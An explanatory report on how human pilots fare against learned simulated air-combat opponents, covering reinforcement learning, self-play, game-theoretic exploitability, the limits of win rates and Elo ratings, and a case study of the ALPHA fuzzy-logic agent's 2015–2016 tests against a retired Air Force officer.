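# Human performance against learned opponents in simulated combat, and how far such opponents resist exploitation

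## Simulated combat, scripted opponents and learned opponents

Simulated air combat is fighting between aircraft in a computer model. People fly some of the aircraft using a simulator cockpit or a headset, and software flies the rest. Air forces use these fights to train fighter pilots and test tactics, and engineers use them to develop software that may later fly real aircraft. For decades the software followed hand-written rules, and experienced pilots beat it easily. Since 2015, experienced pilots have lost in these simulators to programs developed mainly by automatic optimisation, in which a computer runs a very large number of simulated fights and keeps the ways of flying that win. The best-known case is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament sponsored by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where the winning program beat an F-16 pilot in August 2020.

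In this research, an agent is a program that controls an aircraft without human help. A scripted agent follows rules that people wrote, while a learned agent's behaviour comes mainly from automatic optimisation. Pilots beat scripted agents largely by working out their rules. It is much less clear whether a skilled person can beat a learned agent in a similar way by fighting it repeatedly, and one lost match does not settle the question.

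### Why air forces use computer opponents

Fighter pilots need opponents to train against, and real ones are expensive. Under the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates*, the US Air Force charged other parts of the department $14,818 per flight hour for an F-16C, $18,600 for an F-35A and $55,051 for an F-22A. At those rates, an hour of two F-22s against two F-16s costs about $140,000. Private companies supply many of the opponents. *Military Air Support* (2021), by the congressional auditor GAO, reports almost $8.4 billion in contracts for civilian aircraft and crews over fiscal years 2015 to 2021, most commonly to play the enemy in fighter training. GAO found that the armed services used the contracts partly to make up for shortages.

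Live training is limited by airspace, which more money does not create. *Military Pilots Aren't Getting the Training Needed to Fight, Watchdog Warns* (2019) describes a watchdog's report in which an F-35 pilot said that pilots at Marine Corps Air Station Yuma in Arizona lacked the airspace to practise five of nine essential tasks and used simulators instead. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks considers larger ranges unlikely, and adds that limits on the use of radio and radar frequencies and the ability of rival countries to watch also hinder live training against a convincing modern enemy.

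A simulator on the ground removes most of these limits, though it cannot reproduce the g-forces of a hard turn. Expert human role-players fly the enemy aircraft well, but there are too few of them for pilots to train as often as they should, according to the contractor Aptima in *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot*. Software can fly the enemy aircraft instead, with mixed results. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes pilots training against simulated forces that act predictably, while instructors steer much of the enemy's behaviour by hand to keep the exercise useful. Most of the research it reviews aims to make better training opponents, which is a somewhat different goal from making unbeatable ones.

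### Close combat and combat at long distance

Combat within visual range (WVR), or dogfighting, takes place where pilots can see each other, which on a clear day means within roughly 12 kilometres, depending on the size of the aircraft. Each pilot tries to get behind the other and aim the guns, so the fight depends largely on geometry and energy. A hard turn reduces speed, a dive converts height into speed, and a pilot who has run out of both cannot escape or attack.

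Beyond visual range (BVR), pilots fight with radar and missiles, and each has incomplete information about where the other is. Their decisions take effect late and are irreversible. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a paper on an open-source simulator for this kind of combat, gives the example of a missile launched 30 kilometres from a straight-flying F-16, which takes 28 to 36 seconds to arrive, depending on how it steers. In that time the target can turn away and make the missile use up its energy, and the attacker has already used one of a small supply of missiles.

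Modern air combat usually happens at these longer distances, according to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026), but research has more often studied close combat. Of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues tabulated, 11 dealt with close combat alone, 8 with long-distance combat alone and 4 with both. One likely reason is that a duel between two aircraft in plain view is easier to simulate and score. Newer programmes are moving to longer distances. The American Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, for example, is developing software for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range (Wertz, *AIR*, 2026). The AlphaDogfight victory of 2020 was in close combat, so it provides little direct evidence about fighting with radar and missiles.

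### How a scripted agent works

Many scripted agents are finite state machines. The program is always in one of a few states, each with a fixed way of flying, and switches between them when fixed conditions are met. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent of this type that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built as a practice opponent for the tournament. One of its responses was a "flare", in which it slowed sharply when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent would overshoot and end up in front. A toy agent built around that rule needs only three states.

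| State | What the aircraft does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Flies at full speed towards the opponent | Opponent is near and ahead: go to Attack. Opponent closes from behind: go to Flare |
| Attack | Turns to keep its nose on the opponent | Opponent is far away: go to Intercept. Opponent closes from behind: go to Flare |
| Flare | Slows down sharply | Opponent passes in front: go to Attack |

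The flare works well against a pursuer who does not expect it. The pursuer is travelling faster, cannot brake in time and flies past into the agent's gunsight. But the flare leaves the agent's aircraft slow, and it cannot climb or turn hard until it regains speed.

A pilot who has watched the flare two or three times can guess the condition behind it without seeing the code, and can then trigger it at will. The pilot closes from behind, fast enough to meet the condition, and pulls up just as the agent brakes. The climb trades forward speed for height, which keeps the pilot behind the agent. The pilot then dives on the agent, which has little speed left to escape. The program does not change after a defeat, so the same approach produces the same response in every later fight. This is an exploit, a way of playing that repeatedly beats a particular agent because of a flaw in it.

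Programmers can add states, conditions and some randomness to a scripted opponent. They can also use behaviour trees, a format common in video games that arranges conditions and actions in branches and makes large sets of rules easier to edit. But the work is slow, because someone has to interview expert pilots, turn their answers into a model of behaviour and then code the model. Gorton and colleagues point out that knowledge can be lost at each step, which leaves gaps in the script. Aptima, which has a commercial interest in offering something better, describes proficient trainees who "game" the scripted enemy and novices whose mistakes are so odd that the script has no response to them.

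### How engineers make a learned agent

The developer of a learned agent specifies what information the agent receives, what it can do and what counts as success. Optimisation determines the rest, so the developer writes no rule about flares. Sun and Tan's simulator provides an example.

The information the agent receives is called the observation. In BVR Sim it is a table with one row of 40 numbers for each aircraft or missile, covering such things as position, speed, orientation and weapons, for a total of 120 numbers in a duel. The agent's choice is called the action. In the supplied scenarios, the agent chooses every 0.4 seconds among 15 changes of heading, 15 of altitude and 9 of speed, and decides whether to fire, which gives 4,050 possible combinations. An ordinary flight controller then moves the rudder and the other control surfaces. After each step the simulator returns a reward,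 which is a weighted sum of terms for closing on the target, evading missiles, surviving, winning and other things.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. In three-quarters of the studies that Gorton and colleagues reviewed, the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Several of those studies used two inner layers of 256 units each. With 120 inputs, a network of that size has roughly 100,000 weights. It is still a rule, because every observation leads to an action or to fixed odds over actions, but nobody can read this rule as one can read the table above.

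Reinforcement learning is the usual way to set the weights. The agent acts, receives rewards, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Its aim is the policy with the highest expected total of rewards over time,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent acts every 0.4 seconds, a victory one minute away counts for about 22 per cent of its face value. Distant rewards are therefore hard to learn from, and designers often add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour they consider good. DeMay and colleagues warn that these additions can encourage behaviour nobody intended. They preferred to start the agent on easy tasks and make the tasks harder step by step.

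A genetic algorithm reaches the same kind of result by scoring a population of policies in simulated fights, combining parts of the best into new policies, making small random changes, and repeating the cycle until the scores stop improving. The learned policy can be a neural network or a set of rules that people can read.

A learning agent needs opponents to practise against, and their variety largely determines which situations it meets. An agent that trains against only one script may learn only how to beat that script. Self-play avoids this by training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which one side's policy stays fixed while the other side adapts to it, and then the two swap roles. The known weakness is that each side can adapt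 too closely to its latest opponent and lose the ability to beat older ones. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always prepares for the opponent's last move can cycle through the same moves without becoming harder to beat.

The common remedy is to keep old copies of the agent as training opponents. DeMay and colleagues stored past versions of their agent and had the newest version fight them, meeting the more skilled ones more often. Once the newest version won a large enough share of its fights, they added a copy of it to the store. An agent trained this way has practised against many opponents, but all of them are earlier versions of itself, and a weakness it shares with all of them may never make it lose a fight.

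In league training, an agent trains against a pool of varied agents, some of them made to find its weaknesses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the best-known league, the one behind the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which contained "main exploiters" and "league exploiters" alongside the main agents. Many projects use the word "league" more loosely. For *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers drew 75 per cent of a racing agent's opponents from its own past versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies, four of which drove only for the best lap time. In air combat, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out four stages: an aircraft flying to random points, the same simple aircraft attacking with its cannon, self-play,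 and a random mix of the policies from the self-play stage. Neither of these pools includes an agent trained to find the main agent's flaws, so the label "league" on its own is weak evidence of robustness.

### Frozen agents and the people who face them

Training normally stops before a person meets the agent, so the person fights a frozen agent, one that no longer changes while people play against it. Freezing makes results repeatable, but it leaves the two sides in unequal positions. The agent has had far more practice than any pilot could get. Sun and Tan's simulator runs a duel about 104 times faster than real time, so one process running for a day simulates more than three months of fighting. The pilot may have no experience of this opponent, but is the only one who can still learn.

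Like the toy agent with the flare, a frozen learned agent applies the same policy in the hundredth fight as in the first, so a trick that works once may well keep working. But the learned agent's policy is much harder to work out, and training has already removed many of the flaws that its practice opponents could punish. Only testing can show how many flaws remain and whether a person can find them in a reasonable number of fights. The agent could win a short match even if it has flaws that a person would find with more fights.

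In the study of opponents, exploitation means taking advantage of a flaw in the other side's play, and an agent resists exploitation to the extent that such flaws are few, small or hard to reach. Reinforcement learning uses the word in an unrelated sense. There, a learning agent exploits when it takes the action that has worked best so far, and explores when it tries an action to see what happens.

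The significance of the victories over pilots depends on how learned opponents compare with the scripted ones that pilots used to beat, and on how skilled people find weaknesses in the learned ones. It also depends on whether the agents respond to an opponent's intentions or only to its current position and actions, and on how much of their robustness survives outside the simulator.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, but each answers only part of them. Game theory defines exploitability, a measure of how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it, which a record of wins does not measure. Expert assessments, tournaments and studies with pilots in training simulators give the most direct evidence on how learned agents compare with scripted ones. The design of the agents helps with the question about intentions, since an agent cannot respond to anything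 that its observations leave out. The search for weaknesses is easiest to follow in other games, where skilled players have played long series against strong agents and researchers have trained other programs to find exploits. Flight tests address the last question, with real sensors, real weather and safety rules that a simulated dogfight can ignore.

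## What a winning record can and cannot show about robustness

A duel between two aircraft is a two-player zero-sum game when a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, because one side's gain then always equals the other's loss. Such games have an exact definition of how vulnerable a policy is, and a policy can win nearly all its games and still be as vulnerable as possible.

### Best response and exploitability

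The value of a game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A duel between identical aircraft that start from mirror-image positions has a value of 0, because neither side has an advantage. The best response to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use these two ideas to measure how far a policy π falls short in the worst case:

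exploitability of π = v − u(π, b(π)),

where v is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and u(π, b(π)) is the average payoff of π against that best response.

Take an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent.

| Opponent | Agent's average payoff per game |
|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 |
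| Always paper | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Always scissors | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 |

The rock-paper-scissors agent breaks even against a random opponent and comes out ahead against one that favours scissors. But an opponent's best response to it is to play paper every time, and the agent then loses an average of 0.3 points a game. Since the value of the game is 0, the agent's exploitability is 0.3.

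In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Its policy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. As *Student of Games* (2021) explains, an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average to any opponent, even one that plays the best response to it. But it may not win much either. The rock-paper-scissors agent only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

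For the same reason, a match against an excellent player can leave a large flaw mostly unexploited. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that acts at random, but a program playing very close to equilibrium won only about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won against it.

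Exploitability is not a full measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat an agent. The equivalent for a pilot would be how many fights the pilot needs to find a trick that works.

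### What averages and ratings leave out

Suppose an agent always beats 99 of 100 opponents and always loses to the last. Its win rate is 99 per cent, but its exploitability is the maximum possible in an even game. A tournament that picked five of the 100 opponents at random would miss the dangerous one 95 per cent of the time. But a person looking for a weakness does not pick at random, and anyone who finds the last opponent's way of playing can beat the agent every time. The win rate also depends on which opponents are in the pool. Adding another 100 that the agent beats would raise it to 99.5 per cent without changing the agent.

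Suppose an agent beats 99 of 100 opponents and loses to the last. The last opponent need not be a good player. It could lose to all of the other 99 and still beat the agent, a pattern game theorists call non-transitivity. With one win in 100 games, it would probably come bottom of the table, and organisers who choose test opponents by strength would leave it out.

Such cycles occur in real games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites examples from StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beats the superhuman Go program KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

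Elo ratings, which chess made familiar, have the same blind spot as averages. The system gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points means a predicted win rate of about 76 per cent. After each game, the ratings move towards values that would have predicted the result better. A single number per player can only rank players in order, so it cannot represent a cycle in which each player beats the next. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock even though paper always wins.

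Balduzzi and colleagues also examined three Go programs that earlier research had found to form a cycle, in which each program tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other. The programs were Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one using a policy network, which proposes moves. When the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight programs, the ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings within the cycle.

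| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network version | 60% | 42% |

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when players' true strengths do not fit a single scale, their final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, however many games are played. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 per cent of the time. If the organisers schedule only A against B and B against C, A finishes about 380 points above C, and Elo gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating C, although C wins 75 per cent of the time when they play. Other schedules would put B or C first.

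### What a short winning streak supports

Ratings and averages come from many games, but the AlphaDogfight agent's 5–0 victory over an F-16 pilot came from only five fights. If an agent wins each fight with probability p, and the fights are independent, it wins all five with probability p⁵. This is less than 0.05 when p is below about 0.55, so 0.55 is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the agent's win probability. An agent with no advantage, with p equal to 0.5, would still win all five about 3 per cent of the time.

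| Wins in a row, with no losses | Lower bound on win probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Researchers who test programs against each other can run much longer series of games. Wang and colleagues, for example, recorded 1,007 wins in 1,052 games against one version of KataGo, which puts the lower bound on the win rate above 94 per cent.

The calculation assumes that p stays the same from fight to fight, so it applies only to the same player under the same conditions. A 5–0 result against one pilot gives no bound for a pilot with different habits, or for a fight with other weapons or starting positions. It also gives no bound for the same pilot after 50 more fights, because the pilot may have learned from them. Even a perfect estimate of p for one pilot would give only the agent's payoff against that pilot, whereas exploitability depends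 on its payoff against the best response.

### When self-play approaches an unexploitable policy

Self-play might seem to solve the problem, since the agent's practice opponents adapt to it. There is a theorem behind this hope, and it concerns a procedure called fictitious play. George Brown, a mathematician working with the RAND Corporation, suggested the method in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). In each round, each player looks at everything the opponent has played so far and chooses the best single move against that mixture. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game the players' average play approaches equilibrium. (What textbooks now call fictitious play differs slightly from Brown's 1951 version in the order in which players update their beliefs, as Berger notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious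 Play*, but Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates.)

Robinson's theorem applies to a player's average strategy over the whole history of fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player following this procedure repeats one move for a while, then another, in runs that grow longer. Each move's share of the whole history approaches a third, but at any given moment the player is repeating a single move, and a player who always makes the same move has an exploitability of 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who freezes only the latest version of an agent.

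The theorem also sets no limit on how long the process takes. Researchers measure progress by the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found exceptions in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but these depended on how players choose between equally good moves. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) removed that condition with a game in which each player has ten moves to choose from and halving the gap takes about eight times as many rounds.

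Convergence can be even slower. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game in which the gap shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. In one such game, with 76 moves per player, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. The researchers designed these games to converge slowly, and the gap may shrink much faster in air combat. But the general convergence theorem does not show that a given amount of training was enough.

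Population methods try to reach an equilibrium in fewer steps by choosing practice opponents more carefully. They build on the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. The algorithm starts with a few policies, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies, adds each side's best response from the full game, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with only rock, it adds paper. At the equilibrium of the game with rock and paper, both players always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. With all three moves available, it finds the equilibrium of the full game.

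*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended this idea to games too large for a payoff table. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response at each step and simulated games to estimate the payoffs between policies. Training only against the opponent's latest policy, training against all past policies equally, and the double oracle algorithm are special cases of PSRO that differ in how much weight they give to each earlier policy.

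The double oracle version reaches equilibrium in a finite number of steps if its best responses are exact, but that number can be as large as the number of possible policies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for every rule that chooses opponents using only the results among policies already in the population, there is a game in which the method either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every policy first. They also proved that a rule that uses payoffs from the full game can reach equilibrium in a few steps in some of these games, but those payoffs are impractical to obtain when the game is large.

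Air combat allows too many policies for any training run to list. In Sun and Tan's simulator, an agent picks one of 4,050 combinations of actions every 0.4 seconds, so one aircraft alone has more than 10^1,600 possible sequences of actions in a three-minute fight. Reinforcement learning may also miss the best response to any given policy. Fictitious play can work with approximate best responses, but a developer usually cannot tell how large the errors are.

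A single policy frozen from a robust population may not be robust itself. Zhang and colleagues measure a population by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. A population containing always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors scores zero on this measure, because an equal mixture is unexploitable. If a developer freezes one of these policies as the agent, anybody can beat it. To keep the benefit of the mixture, the developer would have to draw a policy at random before each fight.

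The theorems also assume that the game is zero-sum, and the rewards used in air combat training can break that assumption. Sun and Tan's simulator, for example, gives points for surviving and for evading missiles, so both sides can gain from the same cautious fight. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) describes a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which fictitious play circles the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

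### Why a search gives only a lower bound

If the training method gives no guarantee, the remaining option is to look for exploits directly. Computing exploitability exactly requires working through the whole game. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for no-limit poker (about 10^160) or Go (about 10^170).

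Researchers can test an agent's robustness by freezing it and training a second agent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. Because the frozen agent doesn't change, researchers can treat it as part of the environment and train the exploiter with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the exploiter averages 0.2 points per match in a game whose value is 0, a best response must average at least that much, so the frozen agent's exploitability is at least 0.2, allowing for sampling error. It could be far higher, because the exploiter may not have found the best strategy.

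Timbers and colleagues tested how much a search for weaknesses can miss by running their exploiter against opponents whose exact exploitability they could calculate. In most cases it came close to the exact figure. But against a poker player that calls every bet, which is about as simple as an opponent can be, it won only 69 per cent of the possible winnings.

A search that finds no weaknesses is even harder to interpret. In chess, the same method learned to beat an early version of an agent but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the exploiter failed because it started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. The later versions may instead have had fewer weaknesses.

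A pilot who fights a frozen agent is also searching for flaws in it. If the pilot finds a manoeuvre that wins repeatedly, the agent has a serious flaw, whether or not anyone can explain it. If the pilot keeps losing, the agent may have no such flaw, or finding one may take more fights or a different pilot. Pilots and exploiters are likely to miss different flaws. An exploiter can practise far more, but it may need an occasional win before it improves. A pilot who has lost every fight can still notice that the agent always answers a certain turn in the same way, and plan the next fight around it.

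## Expert assessment of one agent: ALPHA in 2015 and 2016

ALPHA was a learned program that flew a group of simulated fighters in combat beyond visual range. In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, fought it repeatedly in a simulator. He never shot down any of its aircraft, and ALPHA shot him down every time. Lee had easily beaten the program the Air Force Research Laboratory used before ALPHA.

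Psibernetix, a small company in Ohio, began building ALPHA with the laboratory in May 2015. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* as an opponent for pilots to train against in AFSIM, the laboratory's combat simulator. Nick Ernest, who ran the company, had developed the method behind it as a doctoral student at the University of Cincinnati. ALPHA's policy was a large collection of if-then rules that people could read, with no neural network. An automatic search did much of the rule selection.

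### How a fuzzy inference system makes a decision

ALPHA is built from fuzzy inference systems. Each system takes a few numbers, sorts them into verbal categories such as "near" and "far", applies if-then rules to the categories, and turns the result into a number or an action. The systems are called fuzzy because their categories overlap, so a distance can be 70 per cent "far" and 30 per cent "near". Formulas called membership functions set these percentages.

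A toy system that decides whether to fire a missile might have two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100: the launch computer's confidence in the shot, and the accuracy of the shots fired so far. A confidence of 60 would count as 0.6 "high" and 0.4 "low", and an accuracy of 75 as 0.75 "high" and 0.25 "low". Each combination of "high" and "low" for the two inputs has one rule, which gives a readiness to fire.

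| Confidence | Accuracy | Readiness to fire | Weight of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Low | High | 50 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| High | Low | 50 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| High | High | 100 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

The weighted average is 67.5, so an agent with a firing threshold of 50 would fire. Fuzzy systems differ in how they weight and combine the rules, but all follow these steps.

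The output usually changes gradually with the inputs, so a pilot may find the rules harder to guess than the fixed condition that triggers a scripted flare. But the same inputs still produce the same output, as in a script.

### From one system to a tree

A single fuzzy system becomes unmanageable as inputs are added, because it needs a rule for every combination of categories. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs, which would make about 10^45 combinations even with only two categories for each.

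A genetic fuzzy tree avoids this by splitting the problem into many small decisions, each made by its own fuzzy system using only the relevant inputs. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen, Kivelevitch and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a problem with four inputs of four categories each and one output of five categories. A single system with a rule for every combination of input and output categories would need 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,280 rules. If the first two inputs are enough to decide whether to choose one particular output, and the other two decide among the remaining four, two linked systems can do the same job with (4 × 4 × 2) + (4 × 4 × 4) = 96 rules.

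However, a tree can miss interactions between inputs in different branches. The designers try to keep related inputs together, but they have to know which ones are related. If they get this wrong, every branch may classify a situation as harmless even though an unusual combination of circumstances makes it dangerous. An opponent could in principle exploit that.

ALPHA had branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness, and the threat to each aircraft. People chose this structure and could write rules into it directly. The university's press release, *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), describes Psibernetix feeding Lee's advice on tactics and manoeuvres straight into the program. So ALPHA is a learned agent with a good deal of human knowledge built in, and nobody has published a test that separates the contribution of learning from that of human knowledge.

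ALPHA could also adjust its behaviour during a mission. If the enemy kept evading its missiles, it changed the range at which it fired, to save ammunition. If the enemy's missiles were better or worse than expected, it changed its estimate of the danger. These adjustments followed rules too. A pilot who worked out the rules might be able to trigger the adjustments deliberately, for example by dodging a few early shots to change the range at which ALPHA fired the next ones.

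### Training with EVE

A genetic algorithm needs a policy in a form that it can cut up and recombine. Ernest, Kivelevitch and colleagues write the rules as a string of digits, where each digit is the output of one rule. A system with nine rules might become 012123133. ALPHA's predecessor, LETHA, which led simulated aircraft past missile sites, needed 448 digits. It would have needed more than 600 trillion as a single fuzzy system.

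For ALPHA, Psibernetix replaced the ordinary genetic algorithm with its own training system, EVE, a genetic fuzzy tree that creates and tunes other genetic fuzzy trees. The company had trained EVE partly by applying it to itself. Ernest and Cohen (2015), in *Fuzzy Logic Based Intelligent Agents for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, compared the two training methods on LETHA, using 12 missions not used in training. Agents trained by the genetic algorithm succeeded in 96 per cent of runs on average, and those trained by EVE in 99.7 per cent. EVE was also more than ten times faster. But LETHA's enemies were simple programmed threats, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the agents would perform against humans.

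Training began with many random versions of ALPHA, each in its own copy of the simulator. EVE then bred later generations from the best performers. Reilly said a $500 desktop computer was enough for this training.

ALPHA first trained against the laboratory's existing program, which Ernest, Cohen and colleagues call the baseline controller. They do not explain how it worked, but it was probably a conventional scripted agent. Within months, ALPHA was beating it consistently. Psibernetix then switched to static versions of ALPHA as opponents, including one tuned by hand. This resembles self-play, except that the opponents did not improve alongside the agent. The company planned to add more static versions, some aggressive and some defensive, but described no opponent designed to find ALPHA's weaknesses.

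EVE ranked the candidates by a fitness function, the formula that turns a simulated mission into a score. Rewarding kills and penalising missed shots and lost aircraft would have been the simplest choice. The developers wanted more, because two versions of ALPHA could both win without losses although one had spent the fight at the edge of the enemy's weapon engagement zone, the region in which a weapon can hit its target. They therefore kept subtracting points throughout the mission according to how threatened each aircraft was, a quantity they called "defensiveness". In outline:

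fitness = reward for kills − penalties for misses and losses − total defensiveness over the mission.

The last term favours quick, safe wins. If one version takes ten minutes at an average threat of 20 per cent and another takes five minutes at 10 per cent, the first loses four times as many points.

### Four aircraft against two

In the mission that Ernest, Cohen and colleagues analyse, ALPHA's four aircraft start over a defended coastline, with two opposing fighters 54 nautical miles (100 kilometres) to the west.

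| | ALPHA's side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 4 | 2 |
| Missiles on each fighter | 4 medium-range | 4 long-range and 4 short-range |
| Airborne radar support | None | A radar aircraft that sees in all directions |
| Mechanical performance | Same as the opponent | Same as ALPHA |

ALPHA relied on simulated sensors that could be noisy or fail, so it did not have exact knowledge of all the aircraft. It also did not know in advance how many enemies there were, and the opposing fighters could shoot first. The developers present ALPHA's larger numbers partly as compensation for these disadvantages.

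ALPHA's greater number of fighters was a considerable advantage, though. Each opposing fighter carried twice as many missiles as each of ALPHA's, which gave both sides 16, but half of the opponents' missiles were short-range, so ALPHA had 16 shots against 8 at longer distances.

One tactic described in the paper shows how ALPHA used its extra aircraft. Its two outer fighters climbed and approached from opposite sides while the middle two slowed down and kept their distance. The northern fighter fired a missile that the opponents could evade only by turning away from it. The southern fighter then fired twice. Its launch computer rated these as poor shots because it did not account for the first missile having cut off the best escape route. If both shots missed, the middle pair could attack.

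In another mission, the two opposing fighters fired first and ALPHA's four aircraft had to dodge. ALPHA's aircraft survived, surrounded the fighters and shot them down. By then the fighters had used much of their ammunition and could not have kept firing at the same rate for long against four targets. Neither example shows how well ALPHA would do with equal numbers.

### Lee's experience of the two programs

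Lee was an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters using radar. He had graduated from the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, taught the tactics of enemy aircraft, and controlled or flown in thousands of interceptions. News coverage often simplified his background. Defence IQ's *Advances in AI could put future fighter pilots out of work*, for example, calls him a seasoned fighter pilot. His experience suited a test of long-range tactics, but his losses to ALPHA are weaker evidence of how a career fighter pilot would do.

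Lee had been flying against computer opponents in simulators since the early 1980s. He told Reilly that with most of them "an experienced pilot can beat up on it". A program might occasionally shoot down a pilot who was trying something new, but none had matched the pressure and pace of realistic combat. This fits the account of scripted agents as opponents whose habits a pilot can learn and exploit. The occasional losses fit it too, since a pilot has to experiment to find out what works. However, this evidence is one pilot's summary of three decades, and it includes no scores.

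Lee easily beat the laboratory's baseline controller when he took manual control of the opposing aircraft. He fought the mature version of ALPHA repeatedly but never scored a kill, and he lost every time after a long fight. He called it the most "aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible" artificial opponent he had seen, and said it seemed aware of his intentions. He went home mentally exhausted after sessions lasting hours.

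When an earlier version fought a static version of ALPHA, both sides often suffered heavy losses. Psibernetix and Lee then worked together on tactics to make up for ALPHA's weaker missiles and lack of radar support, and to take advantage of the opponents' mistakes and its own greater numbers. The revised version destroyed the opposing side with few or no losses.

### How much weight the assessment can bear

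The comparison's one strength is that Lee flew against both programs, so a difference in skill between pilots cannot explain the difference in results. The paper does not say whether the two tests used the same mission. If the baseline controller also had four aircraft, ALPHA's numerical advantage cannot explain the difference either, although it may explain why Lee lost so completely.

It also does not report how many times Lee fought ALPHA. If he fought three times and lost every fight, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on ALPHA's chance of winning each fight would be 37 per cent. If he lost all of 20 fights, it would be 86 per cent. "Repeated attempts" could mean either. The number of fights would also show how thoroughly he had searched for a weakness.

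Lee was also one of the paper's six authors. The others were two Psibernetix staff, two officials of the laboratory that sponsored the work, and Ernest's former academic supervisor. No independent assessor took part. Lee had helped design the program's tactics, which gave him reason to think well of it. But he also knew more about those tactics than an ordinary opponent would, and he still could not beat it.

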